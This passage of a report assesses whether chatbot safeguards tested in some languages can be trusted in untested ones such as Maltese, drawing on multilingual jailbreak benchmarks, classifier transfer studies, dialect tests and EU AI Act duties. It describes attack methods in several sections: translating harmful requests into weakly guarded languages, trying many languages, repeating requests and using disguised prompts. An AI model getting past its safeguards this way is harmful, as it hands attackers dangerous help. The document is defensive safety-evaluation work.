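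Maltese does not meet the condition anyway. The developer left it out of testing partly because it has little text and few graders, and the lack of text is also a reason to expect weaker safeguards.

### A formula that separates the causes of failure

Instead of treating all languages as alike, a developer could try to model how they differ. Zhang and colleagues propose a formula that separates the causes of failure that a single success rate combines. They borrowed it from item response theory, which examiners use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the students are language models, the questions are harmful requests, and a safe answer counts as correct:

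P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The other terms are:

| Term | Depends on | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | the model | How safe the model is in general |
| δ | the model and the language | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language |
| β | the request | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
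| γ | the language | How much harder the language makes all requests |
| τ | the request and the language | How much harder this request is in this language than β and γ predict |
| α | the request | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, so a model with θ = 3 answers a request with β = 0 and α = 1 safely with probability σ(3), or 95% (all numbers here are invented). In a language where γ = 0.5 and the model's δ is −0.5, the probability falls to σ(2), or 88%. If the request is also especially hard in that language, with τ = 2, the probability falls to 50%. A plain success rate would show the drop from 95% to 50%, but not that most of it comes from this request being especially hard in that language.

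To estimate the terms, Zhang and colleagues sent the 315 MultiJail requests to commercial models in ten languages and collected ten answers to each, 1.9 million in total. Their 61 model configurations are 16 models from five companies, most run at four levels of randomness. Many of the models are small, cheap versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.2 graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 93% to 97% of a sample of 300.

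### One trait, but no fixed order of languages

Refusal behaved largely as a single trait. Models that were better at refusing requests about weapons were usually also better at refusing requests about theft or fraud. In a statistical analysis of the answers, the strongest underlying factor was 7.4 times as large as the next. On XSafety, another multilingual benchmark, the ratio was only 3.3. Zhang and colleagues had set a threshold of 3 for treating safety as one trait, and they call the XSafety result borderline.

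This fits the research on refusal directions and gives a developer some reason to generalize from one type of harm to another. It is less useful for generalizing from one language to another, because a model that is consistently good across types of harm in English can be consistently worse across them in Swahili, which would be a negative δ in the formula.

The ranking of languages by safety also varied from company to company. GPT models often gave the most unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 versions of Grok and all four of DeepSeek. Without reasoning, Grok gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of requests in English and 18.8% in Bengali. Correcting for answers that showed Grok had misunderstood the request changed its rates by less than one percentage point, so misunderstanding does not explain the difference. On XSafety,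 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) found something similar in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Across seven languages, the agents were not consistently easier to misuse outside English, even in Urdu and Telugu, the two with the least text. A developer that assumed English was always the safest language would therefore have been wrong about more than a third of the configurations. For Grok, that assumption would have made predictions for other languages too pessimistic, which does no harm in a safety case. But it would be dangerous for a Grok developer that found Bengali, Swahili and Javanese safer than English to conclude that no language has a higher rate than English, because results from ten languages can't guarantee that.

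### Mistranslated requests

The term τ also worked well for finding errors in the benchmark. Native speakers rated 945 of MultiJail's translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, so 11% were faulty. This surprised Zhang and colleagues because human translators had produced them.

The Bengali translations turned a request for help to "hot-wire" a car into a question about warming one up, and a question about which drugs to sell to children into one about medicine. A Chinese translation turned a request about drugging someone's drink into one about secretly drinking it. All three had a high τ, meaning the models appeared much less safe on them than on the English originals. Only 43% of answers to the Bengali car question counted as safe.

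Translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in τ, so bad translation was not the main reason that requests were harder in some languages. Translation quality mattered mostly at the extremes. Six of the 50 translations with the most extreme τ were severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. Native speakers looked at 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a request that mentioned the FBI or American social security numbers.

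Someone has to clean the data before using it for prediction, because a formula fitted to MultiJail as it stands will count some of the benchmark's mistakes as weaknesses of the models.

### Testing the formula on an unseen language

In the test most relevant to Maltese, Zhang and colleagues left out each of the ten languages in turn, fitted the formula to the other nine, and used it to predict which answers in the held-out language would be safe. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen safe answer gets a higher predicted probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. A perfect predictor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The formula averaged 0.875, ranging from 0.765 to 0.910 across languages.

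For a new language, the formula ranks requests and models fairly well by how likely they are to cause trouble, so a developer could use it to decide what to test first.

Some of this success may be easy to achieve. A predictor that used only each model's average safety scored 0.701. Zhang and colleagues did not try using only each request's average in the other nine languages, or simply combining the two averages. Some requests are hard in every language, so one of these simple predictors might come close to 0.875. The score was the same with and without τ, which makes sense because nobody can know which requests are unusually hard in a language before seeing any answers in it.

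A safety case needs more than a ranking. It needs a level, such as "no more than 2% of harmful requests get a harmful answer". AUC does not measure whether the level is right, as a small example shows. Take one model and three requests for which θ − β is 4, 3 and 2, with α = 1 and both δ and τ at zero. The predicted rates of unsafe answers then depend on γ, the difficulty of the new language:

| Assumed γ | Request A | Request B | Request C | Average |
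|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 6% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 15% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 30% |

All three rows put the requests in the same order, so all three would get the same AUC, although the average failure rate in the last is about five times that in the first. (In the full formula α varies between requests, so changing γ can alter the order a little.)

The developer does not know γ for an unseen language. Zhang and colleagues describe the test in Appendix O but do not state what value of γ they used for the held-out language. They might have set it to zero, which would treat the language as no harder than English, or to the average for the other nine languages. The choice makes little difference to the AUC, but in a safety case it could decide whether the developer may release the model.

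The level can be checked by comparing predictions with outcomes. If the formula is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it rates as 90% likely to be safe will be safe. Zhang and colleagues show good calibration when they hold out a random fifth of the data, but the remaining data include many answers in every language, which can be used to estimate γ. They don't show calibration for held-out languages, though anyone could check it using their published code and data.

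### Predicting from family, script and training data

A developer could estimate γ for Maltese if it knew what makes a language difficult. Researchers have studied this question mostly to predict how well models perform ordinary tasks. *Predicting the Performance of Multilingual NLP Models* (2021) used the amount of training text in a language and how common its grammatical features were in the training data. *Multi Task Learning For Zero Shot Performance Prediction of Multilingual Models* (2022) added measures of how efficiently a model splits the language into tokens. These predictors can be applied to any language with known features, but according to the 2022 paper, they are likely to be less accurate for languages that differ markedly from those used to build them. *Litmus (Re)Agent* (2026) provides a benchmark for systems that estimate missing multilingual results.

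One of the most thorough recent tests concerns mathematics. Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, gave open-weight models the same school-level word problems in 15 languages. They predicted the scores from the size of the model, whether it used reasoning, the number of web pages in the language and the grammatical distance from English. Then they held out each language in turn, and their predictions had these errors:

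| What they predicted | Error without data from the language | Error with ten problem templates in the language |
|---|---|---|
| The average score of all models in a language | 3.2 points | 2.4 points |
| The score of one model in a language | 6.0 points | 4.2 points |

Unlike the AUC, these figures measure error in the predicted level of performance, and they are impressive for mathematics. A safety case needs smaller errors. An error of 6 points matters little if a model solves 70% of the problems, but it makes a prediction useless if the developer allows a failure rate of 2% and predicts 1% for Maltese. Errors of this size were also only typical, and some were much larger. The formula predicted that one model, Apertus 70B, would solve 75% of the problems in English, but it solved 23%. Several large models did much worse than predicted in Estonian, an official EU language.

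The features explained 92% of the differences between languages but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages. A safety case is about one model, so it depends on the variation that Enevoldsen and colleagues could explain least. This variation may well be harder to predict for safeguards than for mathematics, since Grok and GPT models had opposite weak spots.

Adding ten templates in the new language reduced the error by almost a third. Statisticians are developing general methods for making predictions about a new group from which a few observations are available, as in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026). A few observations are less informative for safeguards, because failures are rare. A safeguard that fails on 2% of requests will show no failures in ten requests 82% of the time, and one that fails on 10% will still show none 35% of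 the time.

Evidence on the individual features is mixed. *Language Unalignability* (2026) reports that language family and resource level predicted how well Gemini 2.5 Flash translated in a test of 204 languages, but script did not. The test used only ten sentences per language, and the effect of script is hard to separate from that of the amount of text available. In *TukaBench* (2026), a set of jailbreak tests in African languages, script seemed to affect the LLM judges, which agreed with native speakers least often in Amharic. Amharic has its own script, but it has more digital resources than several of the languages in Latin script.

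In that benchmark too, neither the share of harmful answers nor the share of off-target answers closely followed a language's resource level. Some languages had few harmful answers partly because the models often misunderstood the request. A predictor built on such data would learn to treat languages with little text as safe, and its predictions would be wrong once a new model understood those languages better.

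A language's public resource level is also a poor guide to how much of that language a model was trained on. *What Drives Performance in Multilingual Language Models?* (2024) compared the standard six-class resource scale with each language's share of several models' training data. The correlation was 0.52 for mBERT and 0.18 for GPT-3. Maltese's place in class 2 is therefore weak evidence of how much Maltese a particular chatbot has seen. The developer can count the Maltese text in its training data, which gives it an advantage over outside reviewers.

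### Classifiers in languages they were not trained on

The evidence for classifiers is more direct. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) sorted 100 languages into eight clusters by how similarly a multilingual model represents them. They trained a small classifier on 13 well-resourced languages, one or two from each cluster, and tested it on 11 low-resource languages left out of that training.

The larger version of the classifier had an average F1 score of 86.3 out of 100 in English and between 82.6 (Icelandic) and 86.3 (Javanese) in the unseen languages. The F1 score combines the share of harmful texts a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Training on a language from the same cluster worked best. On six Indian languages, a version trained only on Hindi scored 86.3 and one trained only on Chinese scored 82.7.

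This is some of the best evidence that a safeguard can work in languages missing from its safety training, and that a measured similarity predicts where it will. But the training data and the tests in other languages were machine-translated from English, so the classifier never faced local expressions. On a test that people had collected within different cultures, the larger version scored only 56.8. The safety case also needs the share of harmful requests that get through, which an F1 score does not give.

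The method also does not extend automatically to Maltese. Bansal and Mishra built their classifier on XLM-R, a network trained on text in 100 languages before its safety training, and Maltese is not one of them. The "unseen" languages were all among the 100, so the classifier had already been trained on plenty of ordinary text in them.

In *CultureGuard*, NVIDIA researchers (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) trained versions of a classifier on 2 to 12 languages and tested them on 17. On one set of prompts, the average F1 score rose from 79.1 with two training languages to 84.3 with four, then only to 85.3 with twelve. They conclude that training on a moderately varied set of languages is enough for good results in unseen ones. However, the averages include the training languages, and few of the 17 are unseen when the classifier is trained on twelve. The average could rise because the classifier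 improved in the languages added to its training, even if it did not improve in the others.

### What a validated predictor would have to show

To support the Maltese claim, a predictor would need to give an upper limit on a particular model's failure rate in a particular language. Its makers would then have to test it on languages they had not used at all in building it, even to choose features. Some of these held-out languages should have as little text as Maltese, because a predictor's success in predicting Dutch from German is little evidence that it would work for Maltese.

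The main result would be how often a language's true failure rate exceeded the predicted limit. The average error would not be enough, because it counts a language that is safer than predicted the same as one that is more dangerous. The predictor should also do better than crude rules, such as assuming that a new language is as bad as the worst one tested. Otherwise, the developer may as well use the crude rule, which is easier to check.

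The calculation for seven passes also applies to the predictor. If the predicted limit holds in all ten held-out languages, it could still be wrong for up to 26% of languages like them. Showing with 95% confidence that it is wrong for less than 5% would take 59 held-out languages without a miss, each with enough well-graded requests to establish the true rate. No published predictor of safeguard performance has been tested nearly this thoroughly.

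A developer whose claim covers only the EU's 24 official languages would do less work by testing all 24 than by building a predictor for the untested ones. A predictor makes more sense for a claim about hundreds of languages, especially if several developers share the cost of the tests. Each developer would still have to check the predictor on its own model, since models from different companies can be weakest in different languages.

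## Dialects, local harms and attackers who choose the language

Even an accurate prediction for Maltese would apply only to requests like those in the tests. Premise 4 of the generalization argument assumes that harms, uses and attackers are not materially different in the untested language. But people in Malta may write to a chatbot in ways the test prompts don't cover, or run into harms that exist only in Malta. An attacker anywhere in the world can also switch to Maltese because the chatbot's safeguards are weak in that language.

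### Formal and everyday Indonesian

Most test prompts use the formal written language, while many people type something more casual. To measure the difference, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *IndoSafety*, put 500 harmful or sensitive prompts into formal and colloquial Indonesian and into three other languages of Indonesia. Software drafted most of the versions and native speakers corrected them. Ten models answered in the languages they support, and GPT-4o graded the answers. These are the rates of unsafe answers for the five models that answered in at least two of the local languages:

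| Model | Formal | Colloquial | Javanese | Sundanese | Minangkabau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 13.6% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 11.6% | 19.2% |
| SEA-LION v3 | 11.0% | 14.0% | 25.0% | 25.8% | not tested |
| SahabatAI | 13.6% | 19.8% | 26.6% | 34.8% | not tested |
| Sailor2 | 40.2% | 32.8% | 39.2% | 35.6% | not tested |

Across all ten models, the rate of unsafe answers was only about one percentage point higher in colloquial than in formal Indonesian, and with 500 prompts, most of the differences for individual models could be due to chance. Local languages, which are not dialects of Indonesian, had a larger effect. SahabatAI, a model built for Indonesia, gave unsafe answers more than twice as often in Sundanese as in formal Indonesian.

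A model can fail about equally often in two language varieties but on different prompts. Azmi and colleagues also checked which prompts each model failed in each pair of varieties. Of the prompts that SahabatAI failed in at least one of the two, it failed 34% in both, on average. For Sailor2, the figure was 53%. Some of the mismatch is chance, because a model may answer the same prompt differently the next time. Still, a safe answer to a request in formal Indonesian is weak evidence that the model will handle the same request safely in Javanese.

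Safety training carried over better. Azmi and colleagues trained Sailor2 on 2,014 examples of safe answers, all in formal Indonesian. Its unsafe answers to the 500 test prompts fell from 201 to 35 in formal Indonesian, from 164 to 29 in colloquial Indonesian, from 196 to 45 in Javanese and from 178 to 45 in Sundanese. This supports generalizing from a standard language to its relatives, although the training and test prompts came from the same collection. The dataset also has no harmless prompts, so the model may have become safer partly by refusing too much.

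### Arabic and its dialects

Arabic is a harder case because people use the standard language mainly in formal writing and a regional dialect for almost everything else. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) asked whether results in standard Arabic also hold in the dialects. They collected 8,270 harmful prompts in standard Arabic and translated each into Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic. All six versions of a prompt contain the same request, so a difference in the answers should come from the wording.

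They calculate how much a model's average attack success rate changes from standard Arabic to a dialect, then check whether any category of harm departs from that average change. In an invented example, the attack success rate rises from 4% in standard Arabic to 10% in the dialect for weapons and falls from 16% to 10% for defamation, so the average across the two categories stays at 10%. A developer that looked only at the average would miss that the model is much less safe on weapons in the dialect.

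The models ranked in largely the same order in every variety of Arabic, but a model's score in standard Arabic did not predict whether it would do better or worse in a dialect, or by how much. A developer could therefore use standard Arabic to choose the safer of two models, but not to claim a particular failure rate in Moroccan Arabic.

In *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on prompts by native speakers, and it also performed worst in Moroccan. Its F1 score was 0.96 in standard Arabic and in Syrian but 0.85 in Moroccan, although the training data included nearly 1,700 Moroccan prompts. It also scored at least 0.95 in Egyptian, Palestinian and Algerian, but those figures are less informative. All the harmless prompts in those three dialects concern adult content, so the classifier could have done well by recognizing the topic.

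Zaghouani and colleagues also sent 500 harmful prompts to seven chatbots, which gave unsafe answers to between 0.2% and 4.6% of them. This is the best evidence that current models handle Arabic dialects well, but it includes few prompts in any one dialect. They sampled in proportion to the full dataset, so about half the prompts were in standard Arabic and only about 50 were in Moroccan. If a model gave five unsafe answers, all to Moroccan prompts, its overall rate would be 1% but its Moroccan rate would be about 10%. The LLM that judged the answers also tended to miss unsafe ones and agreed with a human grader only 78% of the time.

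### Romanized spelling, mixed languages and dialects of English

Romanized text such as Arabizi may be difficult for classifiers too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested classifiers in 11 languages on hateful statements that contain no slurs or insults. The larger of two Qwen3Guard models missed 9% of these in English and 77% in romanized Hindi. PolyGuard missed 1% in English and 40% in romanized Hindi, although Hindi is one of its training languages. The test did not include Hindi in its own script, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from the spelling. The test was also outside both classifiers' main task, which is screening requests to chatbots.

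There is less evidence on code-switching, because most safety tests leave out mixed-language text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites one study in which mixed-language queries led to unsafe behaviour more often than English ones. According to *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (2025), an Arabic model handled mixtures of Arabic and English almost perfectly, so a harmful request in mixed language may well get a competent answer. Malta's official languages are Maltese and English, and a test in pure Maltese would not cover messages that combine them.

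Dialects matter even in English, the language with the most data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive when they were written in African American English. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) documents biases against the same dialect in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. These findings count against a claim that the product works equally well for everyone, but not against a claim about misuse, because blocking harmless messages does not help an attacker. The bias also makes classifiers harder to fix, because a stricter classifier that catches more harm in a dialect may also block more of its speakers' ordinary messages.

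Prompts written by native speakers can still leave out dialects and slang. A native speaker wrote all 2,951 prompts in *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) in Standard Albanian. The paper calls the absence of slang and of the two main dialects, Gheg and Tosk, a significant gap because people often express harmful ideas informally.

A pass in the standard language therefore supports a claim about that variety and, more weakly, about casual writing that stays close to it. It does not support a claim about distant dialects such as Moroccan Arabic, or about romanized and mixed text. A small test of each of these is enough to detect large gaps. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* calculates that if the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 cases per variety give an 80% chance of detecting a variety whose error rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference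 takes about 800 cases.

### Harms with no English counterpart

In South Korea, many tenants pay their landlord a large deposit, called *jeonse*, instead of monthly rent, and fraudsters steal some of these deposits. An English test set is unlikely to include a request for help with this fraud, so a translation of it is unlikely to include one either. A translated test can show whether a model handles the same harms in another language, but it won't cover harms that the writers of the English test didn't think of.

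Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, started from the country instead. For each of ten countries they covered five categories of harm, with five topics per category that are the same everywhere and five local ones. A language model with web search proposed the local topics, and two native speakers ranked them. Each topic has three requests, and each request has three disguised versions that had already worked on other models, which makes 450 prompts per country. These are the attack success rates for some of the models:

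| Model | United States | Spain | South Korea | United Arab Emirates | Average of ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 9.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.0% | 4.2% | 7.1% | 21.1% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 7.1% | 19.6% | 29.1% | 40.4% | 18.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1% | 48.2% | 38.9% | 26.2% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 45.8% | 61.8% | 78.4% | 43.4% |
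| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 50.2% | 45.3% | 63.8% | 47.1% |

Across ten leading models, the average failure rate was 34.5% for the United States and 57.0% for the United Arab Emirates. Results from a single country can be misleading. Grok failed on 3% of the American prompts but on at least 21% of those for every other country. Earlier Grok models had been least safe in English on the translated MultiJail prompts, so a developer that relied on that test would have expected Grok to do worst on the American prompts.

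The figures do not isolate the effect of local harms. Each country has its own prompts and one language, so a higher success rate may come from the topic, the language or a more effective disguise. The averages also combine local topics with shared ones and count partial or indirect guidance as a success.

Lee and colleagues separated language from setting in their test of national-security risks by preparing 670 tasks in four versions, in English or Korean and with an American or a Korean setting. In the Korean setting, for example, a Korean military test site replaced an American one. All 14 models gave less harmful answers in English when the setting was Korean, although the researchers had expected that setting to get past safeguards designed around Western examples. On the 100-point harm scale, the Korean setting lowered scores by about 4 points on average, compared with about 10 for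 the Korean language.

The effects of language and setting did not add up in every model. For two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, switching from English to Korean lowered the harm score by 7 to 8 points less in Korean scenarios than in American ones. A developer that measured the effect of Korean only with American scenarios would have overestimated the protection in Korean ones.

South Korea thus looks safer than the United States in one benchmark and more dangerous in the other. The way the researchers wrote the prompts may explain much of the difference. Lee and colleagues kept the harmful intent fixed and changed the names and institutions, so every Korean task had an American counterpart. They also believe that their disguises, which red-teamers had refined in English on mostly American models, lost some force in translation. Choi and colleagues developed theirs in Korean. Testing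 with translated attacks may therefore make a country look safer than it is against attackers who write in the local language.

### Whether general safeguards cover local harms

The best reply is that most local harms are versions of general ones. Someone who plans a *jeonse* fraud wants to forge documents and steal money, and a model that recognizes fraud should refuse to help without training specific to Korean housing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results support this, since attacks on it succeeded less than 10% of the time in each of the ten countries.

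Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, provide further support, although they emphasize the failures. They began with English queries by 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. One query concerns a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from harm. For each query, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for a good answer. Other models then wrote conversations that followed or broke the rules, and Google Translate put the rules and conversations into ten African languages. Fifteen models had to judge whether the assistant in each conversation had broken a rule. Some of their F1 scores were:

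| Model | Everything in English | Conversation in an African language, rules in English | Everything in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.1 (671B) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard (8B) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

The best models correctly judged nearly all of the English conversations, which describe the same African situations as the translated ones. So the unfamiliar setting caused little difficulty once somebody had written down the local rule. Scores fell when the language changed, perhaps partly because of bad translation. Abdullahi and colleagues removed translations with low automatic quality scores, which left only 39 test items in Nyanja, and native speakers checked 20 items in each of four languages.

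But someone has to write the rule, and a model may not apply what it knows about a country. Choi and colleagues also tested cultural mistakes, such as giving chrysanthemums as a thank-you present in France, where they signify death. The ten leading models noticed the mistake 83% of the time when a short question centred on it, but only 50% of the time when it was a detail in a larger task.

People also disagree about what counts as a harm. *IndoSafety* treats support for regional separatism in Indonesia as unsafe, but another developer might consider such support legitimate political speech. A claim that a model is "safe in Indonesia" is unclear unless the safety case states whose definition of harm it uses.

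This objection is weakest against claims about dangers that work the same way everywhere. A pathogen is equally dangerous in Malta and in Korea, so a translated test can at least include the right questions. For claims about fraud, harassment, election lies or medical myths, people who know the country have to identify the local versions. The developer could ask Maltese experts for a list of harmful requests specific to Malta and test them in English first. If the model fails in English, the developer has little reason to expect it to do better in Maltese.

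### The average and the worst language

An attacker can use a language that the developer didn't test, even one the attacker doesn't speak. Suppose a safeguard fails on 1% of harmful requests in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages and on 40% in the other. The average failure rate across languages is (23 × 1% + 40%) / 24, or about 2.6%. If only one request in a thousand is in the weak language, the average over all requests is about 1.04%. But an attacker who picks the weak language succeeds 40% of the time.

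An ordinary user's risk of getting harmful advice depends on the language they use. French speakers face the 1% rate, while speakers of the weak language face 40%. If misuse leads to an attack on the public, though, everyone shares the risk, which depends on the highest rate among the languages the attacker can use.

Even 40% may be too low, because the attacker can try the same request in several languages. If failures in the 24 languages were independent, at least one attempt would succeed 52% of the time (1 − 0.99^23 × 0.6). Some requests are hard in every language, so the true figure may be lower, but not below 40%. In the 2023 test of GPT-4, trying all four low-resource languages raised the success rate by about half compared with using Zulu alone.

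An attacker can also repeat a request. Zhang and colleagues found that models' answers varied more from one attempt to the next in low-resource languages. If a model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Account monitoring should limit repeated attempts if the classifiers recognize the failed ones as harmful.

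A developer that tests seven of the 24 languages at random has a 17 in 24 chance, or 71%, of missing the weak one. An attacker starts with better information, since all ten models in the 79-language test were weak in broadly the same language families.

### Whether a weak model can still help an attacker

The usual reply is that a model with weak safeguards in a language probably has a weak command of it, so the attacker gets poor instructions. Some evidence supports this. Choi and colleagues tested 27 models made for particular countries, and several with low attack success rates mostly gave irrelevant or incoherent answers. One French model had an attack success rate of only 8% but scored close to chance on a general knowledge test. In *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, the Arabic model stayed fluent in dialects even when its answers became less accurate, so an attacker might receive convincing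 instructions that do not work.

Models can give less harmful answers than they do in English even in a language they know well. When Lee and colleagues looked only at requests that the models had not refused, 12 of 14 models still gave significantly less harmful answers in Korean than in English. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* found the reverse for closed models that had read a translated web page. Requiring an answer in the page's language instead of English raised the harmfulness rate from 50.3% to 57.4%. The increase was mainly in the better-resourced languages, as expected if weak command of a language limits harm.

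The evidence against the reply is stronger for capable models. The ten leading models that Choi and colleagues tested almost never gave irrelevant or incoherent answers in any of the ten countries, though none of the languages was low-resource. Aziz and colleagues tested three small models in low-resource languages. The models refused only about 10% of harmless requests in those languages, so they had not simply stopped responding. But Aziz and colleagues graded only refusals, so some of the answers may have been useless.

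A model may also understand a request in a language it writes badly and answer in another language. GPT-4o had its highest rate of unsafe answers in Minangkabau, and it answered many of the Minangkabau requests in Indonesian, which it knows far better. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered in English more than half the time when the request was in another language. The attacker then gets the model's full ability in English without having to ask for an English answer.

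An attacker would still prefer the weak language unless the model's help in it were very poor. Suppose 1% of harmful requests succeed in English and 90% of the answers are usable, so the attacker gets what he wants 0.9% of the time. If 40% of harmful requests succeed in the weak language, he does better there unless fewer than about one answer in 44 is usable (0.9% / 40% = 2.25%). These numbers are invented, but the developer can measure the real ones by having experts grade whether the answers would work.

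For insults, bad advice and other harms to the person asking, a developer can make its claim language by language, saying that the safeguards work in French and admitting that it doesn't know whether they work in Maltese. But a claim that the model will not help anyone build a biological weapon has to cover every language the model understands, whether or not the developer advertises support for that language. An inability argument may cover the languages the model barely understands. The most dangerous languages are those the model understands well but has had little safety training in, and for a capable new model these could easily include Maltese.

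## What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act applies to the developer in the Maltese example because it sells its model throughout the EU. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Its rules on general-purpose models don't specify which languages a developer must test, but several general duties affect whether the developer may rely on its Arabic results for Maltese.

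### Who owes what

The duties most relevant to misuse fall on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, they must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods and document adversarial testing, which tries to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level". A systemic risk is specific to the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. This definition clearly covers help with biological weapons but probably not an occasional insult in Maltese.

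One could argue that an assessment "at Union level" is incomplete without tests in Maltese, because Malta is part of the Union. A developer could reply that it had assessed the risk in Malta by inference, since the phrase describes the scale of the risks and does not prescribe a testing method.

Other duties apply to high-risk AI systems, those for sensitive uses such as screening job applicants. A general chatbot is not high-risk in itself, but a company that builds a recruitment tool on it would have to meet these duties. Article 9, which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces, requires the company to evaluate risks under both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 15 requires the system to resist outsiders' attempts to alter its outputs, including with inputs designed to cause mistakes, according to the text published by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm.

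The data rules are the most relevant to language, although they don't mention it. Under Article 10 of the EU AI Act, test data must reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system will be used, to the extent that its intended purpose requires. If a recruitment tool ranks applications in Malta and some of them are in Maltese, test data without any Maltese is unlikely to comply. The system's provider must also identify gaps in its data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

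A company cannot easily avoid this by defining the tool's intended purpose narrowly. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the legal definition of "intended purpose", which includes what the company states in its promotional and sales materials. Advertising the tool to Maltese employers would therefore make use in Malta part of its intended purpose.

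The law also gives direct tests an advantage. Under the European Commission's *Article 42*, authorities must presume that a high-risk system meets the rule on settings if its developer trained and tested it on data reflecting the setting where it will be used. A company that relied on Arabic data would not get this presumption for Malta and would have to show that its system was suitable there.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the postponement to the late preparation of technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

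### A ban that covers foreseeable workarounds

The same law added a ban, starting 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban may cover a system whose developer never intended this use if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the safeguards are inadequate.

According to the explanatory part of the European Parliament and Council's text, adequate safeguards should take account of "reasonably foreseeable circumvention of the preventive measures without significant technical modification". Translating a request into Maltese requires no technical modification, and researchers have publicized this kind of workaround since 2023. A developer whose image generator refused such requests in English but fulfilled them in Maltese would find it hard to argue that the workaround was not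 reasonably foreseeable.

The safeguards must also "demonstrably" prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, so the developer needs evidence that they work. The developer could still argue that results in other languages are enough, since the text requires only reasonable measures and doesn't prescribe a test. Courts use explanatory passages like this one to interpret the law, but the passages create no duties of their own.

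### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office can request information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also impose fines, which Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

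The Office does not have to accept a developer's inference about Maltese. According to Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, it may evaluate a model itself to assess compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It could therefore have Maltese speakers test the safeguards. Businesses that build on a model can also report suspected violations to the Office through a channel described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

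In practice, the Office prefers to start by discussing a developer's methods with the developer, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It may also lack the staff to run many tests of its own. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. For now, whether anyone tests a model in Maltese depends mostly on how developers interpret their duties.

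### What the Code of Practice asks of a developer

Most developers of the most advanced models rely on a code of practice for that interpretation. Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the Commission, describes the code as a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that don't sign must show by other means that they comply.

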